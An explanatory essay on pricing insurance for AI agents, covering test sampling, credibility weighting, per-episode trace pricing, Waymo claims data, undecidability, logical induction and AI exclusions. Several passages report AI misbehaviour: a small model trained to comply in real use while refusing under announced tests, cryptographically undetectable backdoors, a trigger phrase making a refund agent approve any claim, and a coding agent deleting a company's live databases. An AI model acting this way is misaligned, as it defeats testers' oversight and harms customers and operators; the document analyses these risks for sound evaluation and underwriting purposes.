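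Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to output "refuse" when its instructions announced a test and "comply" when they announced real use. It did so every time on new prompts. When he reworded the announcements, only 459 of 2,880 outputs were correct, and two-thirds weren't valid answers. He takes this as further evidence that test results are fragile. The result also suggests that testers can vary the wording to check whether something is wrong, though a model that recognised tests by their meaning would be harder to catch.

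The difference in behaviour can't exceed what the cues allow. Santos-Grueiro proves that

V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and in real use, and I is the information (in natural units) that the model's input gives about which of the two it is in. If I is 0.02, a behaviour that never occurs in tests could still occur in 20% of real cases. To keep the difference below 0.1 percentage points, I must be below 0.0000005. Gemini's score of 0.83 is possible only if the cues in that set of transcripts would allow a difference of at least 42 percentage points.

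The retailer can remove the cues by testing on real use. It lets the agent handle live requests, then picks 1,000 of them at random and has staff check the decisions. The agent can't react to being picked because it has already acted. Some real customers will suffer from the errors this finds, so nobody could responsibly test for catastrophic failures this way. The test also can't reveal a fault whose trigger no customer has used yet.

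### Hidden backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor in it. The holder of a secret key can then change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing will find even one input on which the model differs from an honestly trained one. For some simple kinds of model, the paper also proves that even reading the weights and the training data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

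The theorem shows that a buyer can't rule out a backdoor by testing alone, however many experts the buyer hires. It doesn't show that any model on the market has one, and the paper doesn't prove the stronger result for large language models. If a model did have a backdoor, the 3/n limit would still be correct for ordinary customers, who would almost never happen to make the alteration that triggers it.

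Some protections remain valid for a model with a backdoor. The theorem behind randomised smoothing holds for any classifier, so altering the input by less than the certified radius cannot change the vote. The retailer's daily refund cap would also hold.

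## From evidence to an insurance premium

To turn a failure rate into a price, an insurer also has to know what a failure costs. Suppose the retailer's staff have now checked 10,000 randomly chosen refund decisions and found no mistakes, so the failure rate is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. Suppose also that a failure costs $1,000 on average, counting the money lost, the staff time and any compensation. The expected loss is then at most 0.0003 × $1,000, or 30 cents per request. At 100,000 requests a year, the expected loss is at most $30,000 a year.

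### Building the premium

If a loss has size S, a policy with deductible D and limit C pays the part above D, up to a maximum of C. With a probability p of a loss, the fair premium is

p × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where E stands for the average over all the sizes a loss might have.

The average loss isn't enough to work out what the insurer would pay. Suppose nine failures in ten cost $500 and the tenth leads to a legal dispute that costs $5,500, so the average loss is $1,000. If the policy has a deductible of $1,000 and a limit of $3,000 for each failure, the insurer pays nothing for the small failures and $3,000 for each dispute. That is $300 per failure on average, so the bound drops from 30 cents per request to 9 cents. But if every failure cost exactly $1,000, the insurer would never pay anything under the same policy. We can't tell from the 10,000 clean trials which is the case, because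 they contain no failures.

The insurer then adds its loadings. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use this formula:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

L is the insurer's payout and θ is a percentage added to the expected payout. CVaR₉₅, the conditional value at risk, is the average payout in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer needs capital to survive those cases, and λ sets how much of the cost of that capital the customer pays.

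Suppose the refund agent's true failure rate is 0.01% and the policy has no deductible. The retailer can expect ten failures a year, costing $10,000. If failures are independent, the worst 5% of years average about 17 failures, costing $17,000. With θ at 5% and λ at 0.3, the premium is about $15,600 a year, or 16 cents per request.

The result depends heavily on whether the insurer measures the tail over a year or over a single request. The worst 5% of requests include every failure, so CVaR₉₅ for one request is 20 times the expected loss of 10 cents, or $2. The formula then gives a premium of 70.5 cents per request, more than four times as much, because it ignores the pooling of losses within the year. (A fault that causes many failures at once would raise the yearly figure too.)

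### Credibility weighting

The 30-cent bound is a cautious figure, and for a new client it is useless. A retailer with no trials has an upper limit of 100% on its failure rate, which implies an expected loss of up to $1,000 per request. Insurers normally start from what they know about similar clients and move towards the client's own record as it grows. This is **credibility weighting**:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class average, where Z = n / (n + K)

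Here n is the size of the client's record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the standard definition of K, the random variation in one client's results divided by the variation between clients' true rates. If clients are nearly alike, K is large and a client's own record gets little weight.

Suppose refund agents fail on 0.05% of requests on average, and their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. K is then about 2,000 requests, and the price for an agent with a clean record falls as follows.

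| Clean trials | Upper bound per request | Weight on own record | Blended estimate per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0% | 50 cents |
| 1,000 | $3 | 33% | 33 cents |
| 10,000 | 30 cents | 83% | 8 cents |
| 100,000 | 3 cents | 98% | 1 cent |

One mistake in 10,000 trials would double the blended estimate to 17 cents.

More testing eventually costs more than it saves. If checking a trial takes two minutes and staff cost $30 an hour, each check costs $1. Increasing the number of trials from 1,000 to 10,000 costs $9,000 and lowers the expected loss included in the premium by $25,000 a year. A further increase to 100,000 costs $90,000 and lowers it by only about $7,000 a year. The supplier will probably replace the model long before the retailer recovers that money.

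Jang applied the method to 648 crashes of driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, over about 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The data are reports to the American road-safety regulator, not insurance claims. Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles, compared with 5.6 across all four cities. With 47 million miles of driving, Phoenix's own rate received a weight of 0.46, giving a blended rate of 4.4. Austin had a rate of 10.2 but only 7 million miles, so its own rate received a weight of 0.12 and its blended rate was 6.1.

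### When the model changes

Credibility weighting assumes that the client's risk stays the same. That is roughly true of human drivers, whose habits change slowly, but Jang points out that each software release can suddenly change a driverless car's risk. The refund agent's risk can also change suddenly when the supplier replaces the model. The insurer could then reset the weight on the retailer's record to zero, which would return the estimate to 50 cents. Or it could count each old trial as a fifth of a new one, so that the 10,000 trials would count as 2,000 and the estimate would be 25 cents.

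The right fraction depends on how much versions differ, and there is little evidence on that. In Jang's model, the software version that had most of the crashes multiplies the crash rate by about six. But Jang estimates mileage by city and apparently not by version, so the multiplier may mostly reflect how far each version drove. The multiplier also seems to distort the forecasts for new cities. The forecast for Miami centres on 0.7 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range of 0.05 to 11.3. That central figure is far below the rate in any of the four cities with data.

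*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers price coverage for AI agents partly from performance test scores, because claims records lag behind the technology. The retailer can rerun a test on a new model within days, whereas claims take months or years to arrive.

Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, is more doubtful. He writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that he has seen no public demonstration of the whole chain from a measurable signal about an AI system to the frequency of losses, their size, and finally a price. For the refund agent the chain is short, because each failed test is a wrong payment of a known amount. It is much longer for a general score, such as how often a model makes things up. Proeve notes that such a score changes with the test set, the evaluator and the business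 that uses the model.

### Pricing each episode

Xu and colleagues try to build the whole chain from evidence to premium for agents that use tools. They argue that an insurer can't price a model on its own, because the same model may only read documents for one customer and move large sums for another. Instead, they price an **episode**, which consists of one task for one customer and its trace, the log of everything the agent did.

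The method scores each action in the trace on how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when the action happened, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to the agent from the log. It multiplies this score by the action's irreversibility, so reading a file scores zero. It then combines the scores into a probability of loss, and uses that probability, the customer's assets and the policy terms to calculate an expected payout.

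In one worked example, a coding agent repairs how a program reads dates, then runs a script that rewrites records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. The repair scores 0.081 and the script 0.621. The method gives 60% of the weight to the average score and 40% to the worst, for a total of 0.290, which a fixed curve converts into a 22.1% chance of loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues set θ at 5% and λ at 0.3, add $50 for administration, and get a premium of $12,324.

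That premium looks too low by their own formula. They put CVaR₉₅, the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes, at about $18,300. But if 22.1% of such episodes end in a loss averaging $29,200, the worst 5% are all losses and must average at least $29,200. The premium should then be about $15,600 or more.

The method needs a finished log, so an insurer would have to bill after the run or set the price from the customer's earlier logs. A partial log can still trigger a control while the agent is running. In the example, a rule that stops irreversible actions once the estimated chance of loss passes 15% would have stopped the agent at the database script.

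### What the results are worth

Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated episodes. With one flat price per product, the average gap between the price and the expected loss was $17,700 per episode. Basing the price on the customer, task and trace cut the gap to $569. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers would then leave, which is adverse selection again.

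Most of this improvement comes from how the simulator works. It first draws a true failure probability for each episode, then generates the trace by adding a little noise to that probability, so the trace is bound to be informative. Real traces are much less informative. On 5,000 real coding runs, the score had an AUC of 0.637, meaning it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the raw sequence of tool calls reached only 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because customers and claims staff can inspect it. That is a fair reason, but neither method is accurate enough to support a price accurate to a few hundred dollars.

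Xu and colleagues also had experts review the labels for 300 real traces. A second expert accepted 295 of the 300 suggested labels unchanged, but the answers were already filled in on the sheet, which makes agreement more likely. The reviewers gave the reasoning behind the loss a full "yes" in 53.7% of cases and a "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that the audit doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. Those come from rules based on public incidents, because insurers have hardly any claims for agents yet.

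The results on prevention may be more useful. A simulation on 1,000 real coding traces tested a policy of intervening, for example with a human review, whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. This cut the tail loss (the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes) by 72%, to $3,069, and required intervention in 18.8% of episodes. Intervening at every use of a dangerous type of tool required more interventions (25.7%) and left a higher tail loss ($5,018). The 72% depends on an assumption about how much of each loss a review would prevent, but the comparison supports the general point that a well-timed check can prevent a loss that insurance would only transfer to someone else.

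Accurate prices didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent either. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. With λ at 1, the figure rose to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. These simulations leave out reinsurance and the insurer's own capital. Even so, a premium well above the expected loss should usually cover the claims on many independent policies, so either a few huge losses dominate the portfolio or the method underestimates the expected loss.

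### Can anyone insure a general-purpose agent?

Xu and colleagues claim that general-purpose agents are not insurable by themselves, and that an insurer can only cover an agent in a defined role, with fixed tasks and limited permissions. They support this with a theorem. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it states that pricing from traces will beat a flat price per product once the insurer has about

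B⁴R⁴d / Δ²

independent episodes to learn from. B is the largest possible loss, R limits the size of the numbers that describe a trace, d is how many such numbers there are, and Δ measures how much expected losses vary between episodes of the same product. A defined role keeps d small because it limits what the agent can do and for how long. An unrestricted agent, they argue, has no such limit.

The theorem doesn't support the claim. It gives a sufficient number of episodes but doesn't show that fewer would fail. It also compares two ways of pricing and doesn't address whether an insurer can offer cover at all. Suppose every episode of some product had the same expected loss. Δ would be zero, and no number of episodes would satisfy the theorem, yet a flat price would be exactly right.

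The insurer also chooses d. Xu and colleagues reduce each trace to a single risk score and fit two parameters to convert it into a probability. An insurer could do the same with a general-purpose agent's log, and the theorem would still apply, though the prices might be poor. The policy limit also caps B.

They anticipate part of this objection, and reply that compressing the log doesn't produce a contract, because the customer must know which activities the policy covers and a claims handler must be able to check why the insurer rated an episode as it did. This is a sensible argument for defined roles, but it concerns contract drafting and doesn't need the theorem. An ordinary liability policy covers a company's staff for many kinds of work, although the insurer will ask what the business does.

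The assumption that episodes are independent and come from an unchanging source may be the larger problem in practice. It fails when the supplier updates the model, whether the agent is narrow or general.

### Claims against driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have a claims record. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues studied other people's liability claims against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo collaborated on the study with Swiss Re, a large reinsurer. According to Waymo (2024), Swiss Re's data on human drivers covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

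Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. According to Waymo figures quoted by Human Progress, human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared only with cars built between 2018 and 2021, many of which have driver-assistance features, the reductions are 86% and 90%.

The difference is too large to be chance, even with only two injury claims. The 95% upper limit after two failures is 6.3/n, which here gives 0.25 injury claims per million miles, about a quarter of the human rate of about 1.03. The first edition of the study, which Waymo (2023) announced, covered 3.8 million miles without an injury claim. Its upper limit was 0.79, against a human rate of 1.11. The longer record reduced the upper limit to about a third of that, even though it included the first two claims.

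Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the figures, so their final cost was unknown. The reductions are also only in the number of claims, and a premium depends on their average cost as well. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members charge differently for automated miles.

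Waymo took part in the study of its own cars, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, compared Waymo's police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with those of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

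The average combines very different results from different cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company disclosed its mileage.

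Waymo's cars had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The claims study therefore covers less than a tenth of that distance, and the cars in it ran older software.

### What made driving priceable

A driverless taxi carries people along streets in a known area, and most of the harm it can do to others is damage or injury in a collision. An insurer can list those losses in advance. It can do the same for the refund agent, which has only four kinds of action, but not for a general assistant with access to a company's email and files.

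Car insurers also usually learn about losses without looking for them, because someone with a dented car or a broken wrist has a reason to make a claim. Customers seldom report overpayments, so an insurer that covered the refund agent's overpayments would have to pay for regular audits or accept a record that understates the losses.

Miles are a simple unit of exposure for insurers, and a fleet accumulates them quickly. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. A retailer with 100,000 requests a year would have to be pooled with many similar retailers to build a comparable record, and they would all have to count requests and failures the same way.

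Swiss Re could compare Waymo with human drivers because insurers had been covering human drivers for a century. That history gives an insurer an average claim rate to start from while the new technology has no record. It also helps the insurer estimate the size of claims, since repairing the other driver's bumper costs much the same whoever hit it. An insurer covering an AI agent that approves refunds would usually lack this baseline, because few retailers have measured how often their staff approve a wrong refund.

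The retailer could create a small baseline of its own. Suppose it rechecks 10,000 refund decisions that employees made before it introduced the agent and finds 20 mistakes. The insurer can then compare the agent's failure rate with a human rate of 0.2%, and use the 20 real losses to estimate what a wrong refund costs.

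## How computational limits affect pricing

The insurer has so far estimated premiums from tests and claims records. It could instead try to calculate a premium from the program's code, much as a verifier tries to prove a property from the code. Undecidability limits this calculation too, but it hinders an ordinary insurer much less than it hinders a verifier. This claim is inferred from the undecidability theorems and is not a published result about insurance.

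### A policy with no end date

Suppose a policy pays $1 if a refund program ever issues a refund of $500 or more. Suppose also that coin flips determine the program's inputs and that the insurer knows exactly how, so the only difficulty in pricing the policy is computational. The fair premium is then p dollars, where p is the probability that the program ever issues such a refund.

Let p(T) be the probability that the program does so within its first T steps. In T steps the program can read at most T coin flips, so the insurer can calculate p(T) exactly by running it on every possible sequence of flips. As T grows, p(T) never falls and converges to p, so the insurer can approach the fair premium from below.

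But an underwriter wants to know that a premium is high enough, which requires an upper bound. Suppose some general method produced correct upper bounds that converged to p for every program. The insurer could apply it to a program that runs a machine M on an input w and refunds $600 if M halts. The fair premium is $1 if M halts and nothing if it doesn't. If M never halts, the upper bounds would eventually drop below $1, which would prove that M never halts. The method could therefore confirm non-halting for every machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

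For some harmless programs, any method whose upper bounds are always correct will leave the bound at $1 forever, a price an insurer could have quoted without looking at the code. Because violations can be confirmed but compliance can't, an asymmetry described by Pérez-Acle, the premium has a lower bound but no useful upper bound.

### Fixed terms and discounting

Undecidability doesn't prevent insurers from pricing a policy with a fixed term. If a policy pays only for a forbidden refund within the first T steps, its fair premium is p(T), which the insurer can calculate. Most policies last a year, and a computer performs a finite number of steps in a year, so insurers can price them this way.

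Discounting also removes the barrier, even if the cover never ends. At 5% interest, a payment of $1 due in n years costs 1.05⁻ⁿ dollars today. Let V be the fair premium in today's money, and V(n) the part of it that comes from losses in the first n years. Then

V(n) ≤ V ≤ V(n) + 1.05⁻ⁿ

because the policy pays only once, and any payment after year n costs less than 1.05⁻ⁿ today. An insurer that simulates 48 years knows the premium to within 10 cents, and 95 years bring it to within 1 cent. A program that waits a million years before it misbehaves is a serious problem for a verifier, but it costs this insurer practically nothing. The barrier returns if the payout grows as fast as the interest, since a distant loss then costs as much today as a loss tomorrow.

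Running every combination of coin flips is hopeless for any real program, but the insurer can simulate a random sample of terms and count how many end in a claim. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 simulated terms estimate the claim probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence:

ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444

The number of policy terms to simulate is the same for a ten-line script and a model with a trillion weights, but the cost of running them is very different. The refund agent handles 100,000 requests a year, so simulating 18,400 one-year terms takes 1.84 billion requests, which would cost about $18 million at one cent each. A margin of error of one percentage point is also wide. On a policy that pays $100,000, it amounts to $1,000, which may be the whole fair premium. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many runs. Testing single requests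 is far cheaper, but it misses faults that build up over a year.

The insurer also has to know what the agent will encounter. If fraudsters share a new trick in March, the simulated years will include it only if someone anticipated it. The obstacles to pricing an annual policy are the cost of running the simulations and not knowing how people will use the system.

### Prices for claims that nobody has settled

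An insurer can also set a price by judgement. One example is an open-ended policy on the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and refunds $600 if it finds one. The policy's fair premium is $0 if the conjecture is true and $1 if it is false. Nobody knows whether it is true, but many mathematicians would sell the policy for a few cents.

Ordinary probability theory can't justify such a price, because it treats every logical consequence of what we know as already known. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. They instead propose a market that assigns prices to unsettled claims and improves them over time. *New paper* (2016), the announcement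 from their research institute, MIRI, lists "this computer program has a bug in it" among the claims such a market could price.

Each claim has a share worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes proofs day by day. Traders study the prices so far and place orders. A trader **exploits** the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. On each date, these gains and losses are judged across every outcome that the proofs published so far still allow. For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader who buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever.

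A **logical inductor** is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market. On day n, their algorithm combines the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, giving each a budget and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then sets prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing.

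These prices exist only because the rules require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. An example is the claim "this claim's price today is below 50 cents". A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up would profit whatever the price was. If its orders must change gradually, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

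In this market, a share in "M halts on w" works like the open-ended policy on the program that refunds $600 if M finishes. If M never halts but no proof of this exists, the price of the share, and so of open-ended cover on this harmless program, settles above zero. But the price of "M halts within f(n) steps" on day n falls towards zero for any computable f, however fast f grows, so cover for a fixed term becomes almost free.

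### Why the guarantees give no deadline

The guarantees of logical induction concern the long run, but an underwriter needs an accurate price when signing a policy. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor. An insurer that sold a thousand policies at that day's prices could go bankrupt. The definition also rules out only unlimited gains for a trader, and a limited gain can still exceed an insurer's capital.

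We also can't calculate how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable claim and every margin, a day after which the claim's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then take any claim and search for a proof while checking whether its price is still too low after any of these deadlines. If the claim is provable, we eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so we eventually find a deadline after which the price is too low. This would give us a general test of whether a claim is provable, which can't exist for much the same reason that there can't be a general test of whether a program halts. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical.

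A price can also be right on average but badly wrong for a particular customer. Suppose a share pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7. If the digits look random to every efficient trader, the share's price approaches 10 cents as n grows. That price is sensible for customers who know no more than the market, but a customer who knew the digits would buy only the shares that pay out, getting $1 for every 10 cents spent.

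### Bad loans that buyers cannot find

Hard computing problems do more damage when one side of a deal already has the answer. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) begins with a contract built on a 1,000-digit number. The contract pays only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of the number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying two others knows the factors and can value the contract, but buyers cannot, because nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers of that size.

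Nobody sells that contract, but Arora and colleagues show that a similar problem can affect collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), products that pay out of a pool of loans and played a large part in the financial crisis of 2007–09. Pooling should protect buyers who can't tell good loans from "lemons", since a few lemons make little difference in a large pool. Pooling works only if the seller spreads the lemons evenly.

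Suppose a bank has 1,000 classes of loans, with 100 loans in each. In 970 classes, each loan has a 50% chance of defaulting. In the other 30, every loan defaults, and only the bank knows which 30 they are. The bank creates 1,000 products, each made of 100 loans from different classes. A product pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of its loans default.

If the bank assigns loans at random, each product gets about three lemons, and only two or three of the 1,000 products fail to pay. But the bank could put 30 lemons into each of 100 products and none into the rest. About 45% of those 100 products would then fail, bringing the total to about 46. The number of defaults in a product normally varies by only about five either way, so a modest surplus of lemons is enough to push it over the threshold.

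In a market this small, a buyer would notice the same 30 classes turning up together. To hide the trap, the bank needs a far larger market and must concentrate only a small share of its lemons. A buyer with unlimited computing power could still find the trap by checking every set of classes for suspicious clustering, but there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 classes out of 1,000, and many more in a larger market.

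Arora and colleagues assume that no fast method can tell a market with a well-hidden trap from an honest random one. Telling them apart is a form of the **densest subgraph problem**, which is to find an unusually well-connected group in a large network. The assumption is unproven, and it is stronger than P ≠ NP because it requires typical cases to be hard as well as the worst ones. Arora and colleagues chose nearly the strongest version that known algorithms allow, so a better algorithm would reduce the losses a seller could hide.

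The damage is the amount by which the lemons reduce what buyers receive. In the table, n is the expected number of lemon classes, N the number of loan classes, M the number of products and D the number of loans in each product. The formulas leave out constant factors, and the figures use N = 10M and D = 10,000.

| What the bank sells | Cost if buyers can find traps | Cost if they can't |
|---|---|---|
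| The loans themselves | n | n |
| All-or-nothing products | nN/(M√D) = 0.1n | n√(N/M) = 3.2n |
| Products where the bank takes the first losses | nN/(MD) = 0.001n | n√(N/(MD)) = 0.03n |

Buyers who can't find traps do worse with all-or-nothing products than if they had bought the loans directly. In the more common design, where the bank takes the first losses, these buyers lose about 30 times as much as buyers who can find traps, but still far less than they would have lost on the loans themselves.

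It is unclear how far this happened in practice. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) notes that sellers appear to have packed lemons into CDOs before the crisis without buyers' knowledge. That doesn't show buyers looked for the lemons and found the search too hard. Arora and colleagues accept that their theory is difficult to test, because the market left no public record of who sold what, and some traps may remain undetectable even after the losses.

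A used-car dealer can reassure buyers with a warranty, but a bank has no simple way to prove that its financial products contain no trap. Arora and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, a bank could instead design products that resist tampering.

### A developer who knows about a flaw

An insurer of AI systems can be in the same position as the CDO buyers. Suppose a developer learns that a certain phrase makes its refund agent approve any claim, and that the insurer is unlikely to find the phrase by testing. An undetectable backdoor would be an extreme case of such a flaw. The developer can buy a high-limit policy for the same price as a competitor would pay to insure an agent without the flaw.

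The comparison with finance is imperfect. A bank gains by selling its lemons, whereas most developers would rather repair a flaw than insure against it, unless the repair costs more. An insurer can also investigate after a loss and contest the claim if it can prove the developer concealed what it knew. But a developer can distort the market just by knowing more than the insurer and choosing its cover accordingly, without planting flaws or lying.

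George Akerlof described the consequences in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. An insurance version might have 500 developers in five groups of 100. Each developer's expected annual loss is $1,000 in the first group, $2,000 in the second, and so on up to $5,000 in the fifth. Each developer knows its own group and would pay up to $600 more than its expected loss to be rid of the risk. The insurer knows only the overall mix, so it starts by charging the average, $3,000.

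| Premium | Expected losses of those who buy | Average loss per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $3,000, $4,000, $5,000 | $4,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,000, $5,000 | $4,500 |
| $4,500 | $4,000, $5,000 | $4,500 |

The insurer loses money until the premium reaches $4,500, and by then only 200 developers have cover. The other 300 go without, although each would have paid more than its cover would cost the insurer. If developers would pay only $400 above their expected loss, those with an expected loss of $4,000 would leave too, and only the riskiest would remain.

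Now suppose the agents in the two safest groups have a working cap on daily refunds and the others don't. A sound verifier can prove the cap for half the agents in each safe group and returns "don't know" for the rest. The insurer offers the 100 certified developers a separate policy priced at their average expected loss, $1,500. Those with an expected loss of $1,000 would pay up to $1,600, and those with $2,000 would pay up to $2,600, so all of them buy. The other 100 safe developers stay uninsured because the insurer can't tell them from the risky ones.

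An unsound verifier does far more harm. If it also wrongly certifies 20 agents from the $5,000 group, the average loss in the certified pool rises to about $2,080, and the safest developers leave. The average then rises to about $2,860, so the $2,000 group leaves too, and only the 20 wrongly certified agents remain in the pool.

The certificate also has to be cheap. It is worth only $100 a year to a developer in the safest group, who would pay up to $1,600 for insurance and is charged a $1,500 premium. If certification costs $200 a year, developers in that group won't buy insurance. Those in the certified $2,000 group still will, paying $2,000 plus the cost of the certificate.

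Insurers can also separate customers by offering a choice of policies, as Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976. Suppose a loss costs $100,000, and its yearly chance is 1% for a safe agent and 5% for a flawed one. The insurer offers full cover for $5,000, or $10,000 of cover for $100. The price of the small policy equals its expected payout for a safe agent. The expected payout for a flawed agent is $500, but the small policy leaves its developer with a 5% chance of losing $90,000. If that developer is risk-averse enough, it will buy full cover instead, and its choice reveals the flaw. The developer of the safe agent still bears nine-tenths of its own risk, whereas with a sound certificate it could have full cover for $1,000.

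### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of checking automated work will increasingly determine what that work is worth. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on people's time and experience. As the gap between the two costs grows, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

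Suppose a decision by the refund agent costs 10 cents to generate and, as before, $1 of staff time to check. A checked decision then costs $1.10. If the model becomes ten times cheaper, that cost falls by only 8%, to $1.01.

The retailer will therefore be tempted not to check. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to do the same, because each one keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. They also expect more of the profit to go to whoever can take responsibility for the results, including insurers. At the premium of 16 cents per request calculated earlier, an unchecked but insured decision would cost 17 cents, against $1.01 for a checked one. Xu and colleagues similarly propose automating only when the expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and whatever risk the customer keeps.

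But the insurer can set the 16-cent premium only if it knows the agent's failure rate, and someone has to check decisions to measure it. Checking a sample of 10,000 decisions costs $10,000, or 10 cents per request if the agent handles 100,000 requests in the year before its supplier replaces the model. If the supplier replaces the model every month, the same sample costs about $1.20 per request, more than checking every decision would.

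The argument is theoretical and is strongest where people have to judge the result, as with a customer's story about a broken zip. Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI system to check another can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. A proof checker avoids this particular problem because it applies fixed rules of logic. Dafny checked proofs comparable to one for the daily refund cap in seconds, so verifying such properties may become cheap along with automation.

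## What AI insurance covers in 2026

Insurers seldom have a proof or a test result when they take on a customer's AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a mid-2025 survey of the Lloyd's market. Most answers in the survey reflected opinion, because underwriters collect little data on how customers use AI. These insurers still bear AI losses, often under policies that predate today's AI systems.

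### Silent cover

**Silent cover** is insurance for AI losses under a policy that neither names nor excludes them. A general liability policy, for example, covers accidents that injure people, so it may pay if a chatbot's bad advice injures a customer. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category. Many customers count on it. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 businesses in six countries for an October 2025 report. Among those with more than 50 employees, over 60% believed they already had insurance for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content.

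The retailer probably has little silent cover for wrong refunds. American general liability policies cover bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some breaches of privacy. A $40 refund sent to the wrong person falls under none of these. A crime policy covers stolen money, but an honest customer who is refunded too much hasn't stolen it.

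Insurers usually write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder causes the loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the live databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent had a valid access token, so there was no break-in, and a cyber insurer might not have had to pay. The same problem could arise when someone tricks an AI agent into issuing a refund, because that agent also has valid access.

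### Exclusions

Insurers can now use standard wording to exclude generative AI from American general liability policies. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms that most American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026, which National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so a policy with this form could still cover bodily injury caused by a chatbot's advice. CG 35 08 applies to coverage for injury and damage from products and completed work.

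The phrase "arising out of" is broad enough that an insurer can refuse a claim even if AI was only one cause of the injury, National Law Review warns. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A plaintiff could trigger it just by alleging that somebody used AI. Courts read ambiguous terms against the insurer, so it is uncertain how far they will enforce such wording.

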